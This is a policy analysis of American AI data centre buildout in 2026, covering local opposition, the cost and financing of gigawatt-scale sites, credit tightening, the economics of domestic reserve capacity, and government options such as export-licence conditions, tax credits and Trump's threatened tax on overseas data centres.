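Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August survey in which researchers asked 1,000 American adults why they opposed local data centres. The environment was mentioned by 28%, quality of life by 15%, distrust of AI by 13% and the cost of utilities by 10%. The evidence for these concerns varies.

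**Electricity bills.** A site with 1 GW of IT power needs about as much electricity as 1.1 million average American homes. That can raise other customers' bills if power becomes scarce or if the utility spreads the cost of new lines across all customers. PJM's July auction showed that power is scarce there. The effect on a particular household is harder to establish. One respondent said that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data centre opened, but other causes, such as fuel costs, could explain part of the increase.

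A site's water use depends mainly on its cooling. Some systems evaporate large amounts of water, while others circulate the same liquid in a closed loop. The Kansas limit of 100,000 gallons a day is roughly what 330 American homes use, and would take a larger share of a small town's supply than of a city's. Public data on water use are incomplete, and in September Abbott ordered action against data centres that had failed to report theirs.

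Cooling equipment makes noise day and night, and gas turbines add to it and pollute the air. The effect on neighbours depends on distance and design, so a national average would be of little use to them. Generating power on site can protect other customers from higher bills, but it makes the noise worse.

Data centre construction has raised wages for electricians and other skilled workers, according to the Associated Press, but that work ends when the site is finished. Most of the cost is computing equipment, much of it imported, so a large part of the investment does not reach the local economy. Tax revenue can be a larger benefit, though tax breaks reduce it. In CBS News polling, more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it.

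### What companies offer in return

Companies have begun to offer communities better terms. Google and Meta officials told the Associated Press that their companies were increasing payments to communities and sharing more information about their plans. The industry is also promising to accept fewer subsidies and do less harm to the environment. Technology companies promised to cover their own electricity costs under a "ratepayer protection pledge" that Trump promoted. Trump has urged towns to bargain for lower utility bills, money for teachers or direct payments to residents, saying the companies have "plenty of money."

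These offers show little sign of having changed votes. The pledge came before the midterms, and voters still chose limits almost everywhere. Tom's Hardware judged the pledge "too little, too late". But ballot results are a poor test of local deals, because a town happy with its terms has less reason to hold a vote.

Some offers address residents' concerns better than others. A binding contract to pay for grid upgrades directly addresses the fear of higher bills. Texas is considering a standard contract that would make large customers pay the full cost of their connection and a minimum monthly bill. These terms would protect other customers if a data centre used less power than planned. Money for schools does not reduce noise, and no payment is likely to persuade people who object to AI itself.

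### Fewer data centres, or data centres elsewhere

Local refusals have so far held up only a small share of planned capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that local bans have delayed three projects totaling 2.3 GW, equal to 6% of the 38 GW due by 2027. Losing 6% of all capacity would set the industry back by less than a month. However, Betz cites S&P Global figures showing that more than 145 projects had been delayed or cancelled by early August. The counts are hard to reconcile. The smaller one covers only delays caused by formal bans, and developers often withdraw before a council votes.

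A refused project can usually go somewhere else. The country has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so even 500 bans cover little more than 1% of them. But far fewer places have enough land and power for a large campus. A developer can take its turbines and chips to another state, though it must start again on land, permits and the grid connection. If that delays the project by a year, Carnegie's ranking of countries suggests that some of the refused capacity would go abroad.

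State moratoriums could do much more damage. Suppose that states due to host a quarter of the country's new capacity refused all of it for a year, and none of it moved to other states. If capacity would otherwise double every nine months, the country would end the year with 15% less capacity than planned, a delay of about two months. If half of the refused capacity opened in other states within the year, the delay would be about one month. By comparison, losing all capacity outside the United States and China would cause a delay of 2.6 months.

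Most of the effect would come after 2028. The five sites that Epoch AI expects to be the largest by then are already under construction, and vested rights may protect much of what their owners have planned. As new sites become harder to approve, companies have more reason to expand the ones they have. That would keep capacity in the United States but add to the risk of relying on a few giant campuses.

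## How private companies pay for domestic capacity

A developer with permits and a power supply still needs tens of billions of dollars for each gigawatt of capacity it builds. The largest technology companies used to pay for this from their own earnings. In 2026 their spending exceeded those earnings, and more of the country's capacity now depends on lenders.

### What a gigawatt costs

The lowest common estimate for a gigawatt of data center capacity is $35 billion, from the research firm Bernstein. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) breaks the cost down into $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure for each Nvidia GB200 rack. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Columbia Business School paper, estimates $8.2 billion for a 200 MW training campus, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the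 Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia has said $50–60 billion.

Much of the gap between $35 billion and $44 billion comes from different definitions of a gigawatt. Bernstein's $35 billion total implies about 5,900 racks, at 169 kilowatts each. A rack needs only about 145 kilowatts (132 for itself and the rest for network and other equipment), so Bernstein's gigawatt apparently includes cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt of IT power alone would run about 6,900 racks, which would cost $41 billion at Bernstein's prices.

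| Estimate, per GW of IT power | Computing equipment | Buildings, cooling and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, converted | $23 billion | $17 billion | $41 billion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $28 billion | $13 billion | $41 billion |
| Epoch AI | $30 billion | $14 billion | $44 billion |

Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that AI chips take up only about 70% of the campus. If they filled all of it, his total would rise to $53 billion, within Nvidia's range. He counts networking and storage as computing equipment. Substations and grid connections account for about $2 billion of his total. On-site gas turbines would add to the total. At the recent price of $3,000 per kilowatt, 1.35 GW of them would cost about $4 billion, not counting spare units.

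Buildings and substations can last for decades, but owners replace the chips every few years because newer ones do much more work for the same power. If owners replace them every four years, as the Carnegie Endowment assumes, a site needs three sets in twelve years. At constant prices, the three sets cost $90 billion, compared with $14 billion for the site itself. Palladium, a magazine that has examined Stargate's financing, says the site can also lose value when new chips need different cooling or larger substations.

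To compare a building with a chip, it helps to turn each price into a yearly cost:

yearly cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

K is the price, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The formula spreads the price and the interest evenly over the asset's life. At 7% interest, with lifetimes of five years for the chips and twelve for the site, the gigawatt of capacity in Epoch AI's estimate costs $7.3 billion a year for computing equipment and $1.8 billion for everything else, or $9.1 billion in total.

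How long the chips last affects this figure most. In a later cost model, Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of operating capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, including about $0.6 billion for electricity. The yearly cost rises to $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

### Who pays, and who loses if demand falls

Companies combine several sources of money, often at a single site. The sources differ in who takes the loss if customers want less computing than expected.

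| Source of money | Example | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|
| Company cash | Amazon's capital spending | Amazon's shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale | Microsoft's shareholders |
| Lease | Oracle's site in New Mexico | Oracle, while it can pay the rent |
| Special-purpose company | Meta's Hyperion | Meta, up to its guarantee |
| Loan secured on chips | CoreWeave's next loan | CoreWeave, then its backer and lenders |
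| Chip supplier's investment | Nvidia and AMD in Meta | The suppliers and Meta's other shareholders |
| Foreign state fund | Emirati money in Stargate | The fund, if it holds shares |

Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* reports that the five cut share buybacks by 83% as spending rose. This matched Epoch AI's June projection that spending would exceed cash flow by about the third quarter, with spending growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Amazon alone expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026. Its cash flow after investment was negative $42.4 billion over the year to September, according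 to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט*.

**Bonds.** Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in the autumn and received orders for about $115 billion. The longest fall due in 2066, by which time there will have been about eight more generations of chips. Microsoft owes the money whether or not its data centres have customers, so bondholders lose only if the whole company cannot pay. That makes bonds a cheap way to borrow, and even on the longest ones Microsoft pays only 1.05 percentage points more than the US government. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* cites a Goldman Sachs count of $296 billion in hyperscaler bonds this year. The 2025 total was just over $100 billion, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

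**Leases.** A developer can borrow against a tenant's long-term lease. By the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers had committed to pay $969 billion in future rent, the rating agency Moody's told Fortune (2026). Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, which accounting rules keep off the companies' balance sheets. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* explains that hyperscalers in joint ventures usually also carry the risk of delays and cost overruns. They often pay property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent.

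Oracle has tested how firm such promises are. It is due to rent a data centre in New Mexico from a company owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, which has an $18 billion loan for the project. In September, after delays in the power supply, Oracle declared force majeure, a claim that events outside its control temporarily excuse it from its obligations. *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, 董's summary of reporting by The Information, cites people familiar with the loan as saying that Oracle must pay rent even if the power never arrives. Lenders have nonetheless begun to read their contracts more closely.

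**Special-purpose companies** own one project and borrow against its contracts. Meta sold 80% of its planned 2 GW Hyperion site in Louisiana to Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint company, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, about 90% of the project's $30 billion value. That value works out to $15 billion per gigawatt, so the project evidently covers the site but not the chips.

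Meta has agreed to five successive four-year leases starting in 2029, but it can leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the site goes up for sale, and Meta covers any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that Beignet pays at least one percentage point more interest than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, which adds up to over $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta bears that cost through its rent and in return keeps the debt off its balance sheet.

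If a borrower stops paying a loan secured on chips, the lender can take the chips, but by then they may be worth little. CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular equipment, yielded about 17.5% in December, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *موجة بيع سندات الذكاء الاصطناعي تكشف تبايناً في تكلفة تمويل القطاع*. Its next chip-backed loan, which has Nvidia's support, should cost 7% to 7.5% and cover more than 90% of the investment.

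**Suppliers' investments.** Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares. Two of its suppliers, Nvidia and AMD, have agreed to buy $3 billion and $1 billion of the shares, respectively. These purchases are a small part of the total, but they add to the suppliers' risk. If demand for AI falls, both companies would lose sales and their Meta shares would lose value.

### How Anthropic raised nearly $50 billion

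Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was then under $9 billion, and it had no long record of steady earnings to show lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by Campbell Hutcheson, traces the funding and identifies nearly $50 billion of debt.

The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A special-purpose company called AI XPV Platform, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the amount lent never far exceeds what the delivered racks can secure.

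Broadcom, which earns money when Google's chips sell, guarantees most of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then pays the protected lenders what they are still owed, up to $29 billion.

| Part of the loan | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
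| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The junior lenders want 2.75 percentage points more interest than the A2 lenders. Part of this compensates them for having no guarantee and part for being repaid last, so the guarantee alone is worth less than 2.75 points.

The other $15.2 billion is for five data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. At each site, a project company borrows money, builds the data centre and rents it to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. This debt averages $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three-quarters of the typical site cost given by Epoch AI. Van Nieuwerburgh considers 70–80% debt financing normal for such buildings.

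Lake Mariner in New York State shows how the parties divide the risk. The developer, TeraWulf, has to finish the buildings. Fluidstack then pays rent for at least ten years. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a sum towards the debt, a $3.2 billion loan at 7.75% interest. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Google's guarantee for each lease starts only when that lease does, so TeraWulf and the lenders bear the risk of late construction.

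Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Investors lent most of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and some lent without a guarantee. Each completed deal also gives later lenders contracts to copy and a payment record to check. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW by 2028.

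The case is convincing for the first gigawatt but less so for the next twenty, because 87% of the loan for the chips relied on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's. At the same price, 20 GW would require up to $690 billion in loans for chips alone. As of December, AI borrowers had issued a total of just over $500 billion of debt in 2026. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion of the larger loans, it would be liable for about $600 billion, and lenders would have to consider whether it could pay.

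### Signs of strain

Van Nieuwerburgh, writing five months earlier, was more concerned with who would bear the losses than with whether the money could be raised. In his view, leases and special-purpose companies spread risk among more investors and make it harder to see, but don't reduce it. The investors also rely on the same few tenants, whose income depends on demand for AI. If that demand shrank, hyperscalers would probably leave rented sites first and keep their own sites full.

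He estimates that building 200 GW in the United States by 2032 would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 2.8% of economic output a year. Railway building averaged 2.4% of output between 1865 and 1890. Earlier booms of this kind often ended in financial trouble when demand fell short of expectations or credit tightened, though he thinks it is too early to predict that here.

Credit tightened in the autumn of 2026. In October, *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reported that Wall Street seemed to be reaching its limit. By November the best-rated data centre bonds yielded around 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year, and at least 18 riskier financings had yields of 10% or more. *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (Infobae, 2026) also reports that loans secured on chips suffered most, because investors feared that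 the debt would outlast the technology. The head of the investment firm Ares stayed out, saying he did not know how to judge how quickly chips lose value.

Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) is the most direct challenge to Hutcheson's argument. Anthropic's buildout depended on guarantees from the leading technology companies, but some banks said they would hesitate to finance more deals even with such guarantees.

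Higher interest rates alone would not stop construction. Under the same assumptions as before, a gigawatt of capacity costs $8.5 billion a year at 5% interest, $9.1 billion at 7% and $10.6 billion at 12%. On Carnegie's figures, it earns about $24 billion a year when full, enough to cover any of these costs. Lenders worry about whether it will stay full and how soon its chips will be out of date. A developer that only rents out the building can absorb much less of a rate increase. 董 gives the example of a project with an expected return of 12%, which makes no sense if the interest rate on its loan is nearly as high.

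Money has therefore become scarce for only some borrowers. Over three months, the extra yield that investors demand rose by 1.18 percentage points for data centre bonds and 0.18 points for hyperscalers' bonds, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for hyperscaler bond sales in 2027 to $440 billion. As of October, no major data centre deal had collapsed for lack of lenders. If the strain lasts, hyperscalers will keep building while the smaller developers that supply much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's capacity fall behind.

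Some of the difficulty may come later, when construction loans need refinancing. Callanan and Seligson (2025), in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*, noted that many would reach that point in three to five years. Loans from 2025 will come due between 2028 and 2030, just as the first chips at those sites need replacing.

### The expansion that Abilene lost

OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to add nearly a gigawatt to the 1.2 GW Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. Palladium reports that the parties had drawn up the papers and arranged the financing, but negotiations stalled in the first half of 2026 after OpenAI revised its forecasts and decided the expansion no longer suited it. The existing campus still serves OpenAI. Its developer, Crusoe, borrowed $2.3 billion and then $7.1 billion for it.

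Lenders were ready to lend, so the episode is poor evidence of a shortage of money. It shows how much a site can depend on one customer. Palladium argues that the contracts separated the risks of developer, owner and tenant on paper, but all those risks depended on OpenAI's forecast. No insurance covered a fall in demand, and OpenAI had no established market where it could pass its share to someone else. Palladium calls for standard contracts that investors can compare and trade, as they do with mortgages.

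If the owner of a finished data centre goes bankrupt, the buildings, chips and grid connection remain in the United States and another company can buy them cheaply, whereas a cancelled expansion adds no domestic capacity. After a long slump, such as five years without investment, the country would still have powered buildings, but the chips in them would be outdated. Fibre-optic cable from the 1990s boom, by contrast, stayed useful for decades.

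### Gulf money in American sites

The US government has used access to chips to attract foreign money for data centres at home. According to Reuters, the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States and to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology.

Reuters gives no amount for the American investment, but puts the cost of the 1 GW Stargate UAE at $30 billion. If the Emiratis spent as much in the United States, they could pay for about 0.7 GW of IT power at Epoch AI's price. How much capacity this would add depends on what is limiting American construction. Where developers lack turbines or permits, another investor's money mostly replaces money they could have raised elsewhere. But since credit tightened in the autumn, a state fund that accepts long delays could fund projects that banks now refuse.

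Foreign finance does not by itself weaken a domestic reserve. An Emirati fund that owns shares in a Texas data centre cannot move the building abroad, and a war in the Gulf would not shut it down. A foreign lender normally has no say over the chips as long as the borrower keeps paying. Foreign control is a greater risk, because a majority owner could choose the tenants or refuse to hand over chips in an emergency. A foreign company that uses the chips itself, as G42 does at Lake Mariner, also occupies capacity that American developers would need. A reserve contract should therefore give those developers a right to the chips regardless of who owns the site.

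A greater weakness is that an attack that closed the Gulf clusters could also stop Gulf investment, just when American companies needed to build faster. Suppose the Gulf states were paying for a tenth of new American capacity and nobody replaced their money. Capacity that doubles every nine months would grow about 2.5-fold in a year. Without that tenth, the country would end the year with 6% less capacity than it would otherwise have had, a delay of about three and a half weeks. The delay would be longer if other investors also pulled back.

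### What a gigawatt of reserve costs

Suppose a developer wants 1 GW of domestic capacity in case it loses a cluster of that size abroad. It could keep a powered site without chips, install chips and leave them idle, or rent the chips out on condition that it can take them back. The costs below use Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt and assume 7% interest, with chips lasting five years and the site twelve. They leave out staff, upkeep and property tax.

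| Form of reserve | Yearly cost | Time until it can train a model |
|---|---|---|
| Powered site, no chips | $1.8 billion | 6–12 months |
| Site with idle chips | $9.1 billion | Days |
| Chips rented out, price cut by 10% for the right to reclaim them | $2.4 billion | Days |
| Chips rented out, price cut by 5% | $1.2 billion | Days |

Keeping idle chips in reserve is a bad investment for a private company. Building a replacement gigawatt takes about 30 months at best, so the reserve would save at most 30 months of revenue, or nearly $60 billion after electricity costs. Dividing the reserve's yearly cost by that sum gives a break-even risk of about 16% a year, roughly three times the 5% assumed earlier for one host country. To break even, the developer would have to expect to lose its foreign cluster about once every six years. The chips would also age, and as the company grew, the reserve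 would replace an ever smaller share of its capacity.

An empty site comes closer to paying for itself, breaking even at a yearly risk of 5.5% to 7%. It shortens the wait by 18 to 24 months, which is worth about $24–32 billion after the developer has bought the chips. But a developer that fills the site can earn roughly $14 billion a year after capital costs and electricity, so it will keep the site empty only if someone else pays, most likely the government.

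Renting the chips out avoids most of this loss, because customers cover the cost of the site until the emergency. They would want a discount for accepting that the owner may take the chips back. No public contract shows how large that discount would be, so the 5% and 10% in the table are only illustrations. Companies that process large batches of data overnight might accept the smaller discount, while a hospital might refuse at any price.

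Even after reclaiming chips, the developer would still have a gigawatt less than before the loss. The contract would only determine in advance whose work stops, but that is enough to keep a training run going. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 13% of the chips in a gigawatt, so a developer that wanted to protect only its final run could limit the clause to that share. With a 10% discount, the clause would cost about $320 million a year.

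## What government could do to keep training capacity at home

Securing the right to reclaim enough chips for one training run costs a developer about $320 million a year, and a developer will pay this only if it expects to lose more than that without the right. The main economic argument for public action is that the rest of the country may also lose when a foreign cluster fails, and the developer has no reason to count that loss.

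### When private decisions fall short

Suppose a reserve costs C a year, and the foreign cluster it backs up has a yearly chance q of failing. If the cluster fails, the reserve saves its owner L and saves everyone else in the country E. The company gains from buying the reserve if:

q × L ≥ C

The country gains if:

q × (L + E) ≥ C

Public money makes sense only when the country would gain and the company would not. Keeping a gigawatt of chips idle costs $9.1 billion a year. If the risk of a failure is 5% a year, the idle chips save their owner about $2.9 billion a year on average. Public spending on the other $6.2 billion is justified only if a failure would cost the rest of the country at least $124 billion. For a powered site without chips, that threshold is $4–12 billion.

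E is the least certain number here. It includes the harm to the armed forces and other users if American models improve more slowly, and the higher prices everyone pays when a developer bids for replacement chips. It can also be negative. If OpenAI lost a cluster and its customers moved to Google, Google would gain much of what OpenAI lost. The case for public action is therefore weak when one company loses one site, and much stronger when a single event hits several developers.

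Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a heavy concentration of data centres in the Gulf would bring risks that "the market may not price in". They point to the region's wars, its governments' ties to China and those governments' wish to use AI for surveillance.

Ordinary demand already keeps most capacity at home. About 72% of the computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States, and losing all capacity outside the United States and China would undo less than three months of growth. Economists at the bank UBS expect the largest technology firms to spend up to $1.8 trillion on AI in 2027, mostly on data centres, according to WFTV. A general subsidy would add little to spending on that scale. Public money could do more for reserves, which earn nothing in normal times, and for projects delayed by permits or power shortages.

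If the government promises to find chips for companies after an attack, those companies also have less reason to avoid dangerous places or pay for their own reserves.

| Instrument | Who pays | Intended change | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax or ban on building abroad | Companies and their foreign customers | Companies build at home instead | They cancel the project or rent from a foreign builder |
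| Conditions in export licences | Chip makers and their buyers | Foreign projects come with safeguards | Many countries need no licence |
| Tax credits and faster write-offs | Taxpayers | More domestic projects become profitable | Most of the money goes to projects already planned |
| Loan guarantees | Taxpayers, if borrowers default | Smaller developers can borrow | Many borrowers default in the same slump |
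| Long-term government purchases | Taxpayers, less any resale income | Builders get a dependable customer | The government outbids private users for scarce chips |
| Payments for reserve capacity | Taxpayers, or developers with foreign sites | Owners agree to hand over chips | The chips are unsuitable or unavailable |
| Emergency powers | Mainly the customers who lose their place | Training goes to the front of the queue | Lawsuits cause delay, and investors avoid American sites |

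### The tax threat of November 2026

President Trump made his threat at a White House press conference on 20 November 2026. He began by ruling out foreign data centres, then said companies could build them but would pay "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would "take all of them" and that the United States had already let chip manufacturing move abroad, with very destructive results.

*Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump singled out a proposed data centre in Finland. TechRadar, citing the BBC, identifies it as part of Google's investment there. According to IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026), Google has committed €13 billion over two years, which also covers clean energy and local partnerships.

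Trump named no tax rate or starting date. BusinessToday's *‘Tremendous tax’* reports that he also did not say whether existing sites would have to pay. The White House's summary of the briefing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), includes his promise to stop construction abroad but no method for doing so.

The legal basis is just as unclear. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Bragg (2026) notes in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress or rely on existing powers. A tariff would be a poor fit because a building in Finland is not an import. IBTimes UK also points to *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the main emergency law for economic sanctions does not authorise tariffs. Export controls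 would be more direct, since the government can refuse to let the chips leave. But after the November changes, it would need a new rule to block shipments to Finland.

Even a lawful tax might add little capacity at home. Carnegie estimates that opening a year late costs about $550 million per 100 MW. A company that could open a gigawatt data center in Finland a year sooner than in Ohio would rather pay up to $5.5 billion in tax than wait. A higher tax might persuade it to wait, but would not give Ohio more transformers or turbines. If power is the limit, the company will either displace another American project or build nothing.

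A tax on American companies that build data centres abroad would also be easy to avoid. G42 is building Stargate UAE and will probably own its chips, while OpenAI plans only to use them. The tax therefore might not apply to OpenAI's largest foreign project, but could apply to a data centre that Google builds for its European customers. Extending the tax to rented capacity would cover projects like Stargate UAE, but would also raise the price of American AI services abroad.

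Critics of the plan mostly pointed to the needs of those foreign customers. Some governments require companies to keep data in the country, and distant servers respond more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* warns that American firms could lose such markets. The legal requirement is the stronger objection, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that slower responses matter little for most current uses of AI, though they expect that to change.

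Some in the Gulf saw an opening for local firms. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* quotes David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, who called unpredictable American policy both a risk and "a tremendous opportunity". The head of Strataphy, a Saudi cooling company, said he would welcome limits on his American competitors but did not expect them. The tax was still a threat when these reactions appeared on 26 November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, so Trump would need their votes to pass it.

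### Rules aimed at Chinese access

The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access four days before Trump's threat. Both responded to fears about China, but they have different aims. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries, and restates the government's support for "the global adoption of American technology".

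Renting was a large gap in the controls. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said much of Malaysia's rapid building served ByteDance and other Chinese firms.

The rule took effect on 19 November and makes chip suppliers responsible for getting the licence. Sites that share work count together towards the limit of about 760 H100s for Chinese customers, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers that train or provide models on behalf of Chinese firms. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier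 knows of a prohibited use.

Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS will judge applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where advanced chips already needed a licence, because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for companies headquartered in the United States, provided the supplier reports the shipments. An American company can therefore build in Malaysia more easily than a foreign competitor, but the tax Trump threatened the same week would penalise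 it for doing so.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreign users who reach the chips through a cloud service. It had not become law by 22 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026), and Tom's Hardware describes it as stuck in the Senate. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to start again.

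Both measures concern who uses the chips, but domestic training capacity also depends on where the chips are. A data centre in Malaysia with only American customers complies with the rule but would not help a developer that lost access to Malaysia. The rule could even reduce the capacity available at home, because it does not forbid Chinese companies that lose their chips in Malaysia from renting some in the United States instead. The Act might prevent this, because it would control access to chips as well as shipments.

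### Conditions in export licences

A licence could instead include conditions that protect domestic capacity. The United States has already done this for chip sales to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, with conditions. The exports must not take factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.

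The same idea could apply to American clusters abroad. BIS might approve a gigawatt cluster in the Gulf only if the developer had a contract for enough replacement chips in the United States to handle its largest current training run. At the rates above, the contract would add about $320 million a year to the cost of a foreign site that earns around $24 billion a year when full. A much cheaper condition would require the developer to keep recent checkpoints in the United States.

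Conditions work only where the government requires a licence. They could cover the UAE and Malaysia if BIS narrowed the exemptions for American companies, but not most of Europe. The gap in Europe may be acceptable because the risk of losing a site is lower there. Checking compliance is the larger difficulty, because BIS would have to know whether the replacement chips were suitable for training and whether their owner had promised them to anyone else.

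### Tax credits, guarantees and purchases

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it invests. A faster write-off lets the company deduct the full cost of equipment in the first year instead of over several years. American law already allows this for new equipment, and Congress made the rule permanent in 2025.

Faster write-offs are worth fairly little because they only change when a company pays tax. A 100 MW site needs roughly $3 billion of computing equipment. At the 21% federal tax rate, deducting that saves $630 million, whether the company deducts it all in the first year or over five years. Spreading the deduction over five years makes the saving worth about $67 million less at a 6% discount rate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that ending the first-year write-off would cost their model site $61 million, about a ninth of the cost of a year's delay.

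Larger tax breaks can have more effect but cost much more. India offers foreign data centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues value at over half a billion dollars for a 100 MW site. A year's head start is worth about the same. The researchers would rather the government speed up approvals, because the industry is already profitable and the government would give up far less revenue.

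The main problem with any broad credit is that it pays for projects that would happen anyway. Suppose companies already plan to build 10 GW at home, and a 5% credit persuades them to build 1 GW more. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the credit is worth $2.2 billion per gigawatt, so the government pays $24.2 billion across all 11 GW to gain one. A credit limited to sites that agreed to keep chips available for emergencies would cost less and would pay for something companies don't already provide.

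Under a **loan guarantee**, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, which OpenAI helped to fund, argued in 2025 that data centres and power companies had no trouble attracting private money. It therefore recommended using public money to cover risks that private investors avoid, and proposed guarantees for hubs that would pair 2 GW data centres with at least as much nuclear power.

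Credit has since tightened for smaller developers, which strengthens the case for guaranteeing loans for some data centres as well. Lowering the interest rate from 12% to 7% would save a developer about $1.5 billion a year per gigawatt. If the government guaranteed a $35 billion loan with a 3% yearly chance of default, and recovered half of the money after a default, the average cost would be about $500 million a year. But the losses would probably come all at once, when demand for AI fell and many borrowers defaulted together. The government would then hold powered sites with ageing chips, which would be a poor investment, although the sites could serve as part of a reserve.

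A long-term government contract to buy computing time would help most when a project lacks a dependable customer, as the cancelled expansion at Abilene did. CSIS proposed similar contracts for nuclear power, in which the Energy Department would commit to buying a plant's output and later sell that commitment to private firms.

The government could apply the same approach to computing by buying a gigawatt of capacity for $24 billion a year and reselling it on condition that it could take the chips back in an emergency. It would lose $2.4 billion a year if buyers paid 10% less because of that condition, and the whole $24 billion if nobody wanted the chips. At present, the more likely problem is that a large public buyer would push up rents, which are already rising.

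### Paying for a reserve

Grid operators such as PJM hold auctions in which power stations promise to be available during a shortage. The government could buy training capacity in the same way. Owners of American clusters would bid for a yearly payment and, in return, agree to hand over a set number of chips within days if officials declared an emergency. Officials would need to test the arrangement, for example by moving a small training run to the reserved chips at short notice.

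Reserving enough capacity for five runs the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.6 billion a year if customers wanted a 10% discount for accepting the clause. If an emergency that stopped those runs had a 5% chance of happening each year, the reserve would pay for itself if it prevented at least $32 billion of losses each time. At a 1% chance, it would have to prevent $160 billion. The second figure is hard to justify for delays of a few months, unless the country also lost an important military or technical lead because of the delay.

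Taxpayers don't have to pay for all of this. The government could charge developers for the risk that their foreign clusters create, as an insurer would. If losing a cluster would cost the rest of the country $20 billion, a fair yearly charge would be $1 billion for a site with a 5% yearly risk of loss and $100 million for one with a 0.5% risk. Such a charge would push companies away from war zones without stopping them from building in safe countries. Trump's threat did not distinguish between war zones and safe countries, and the only project he singled out was in Finland.

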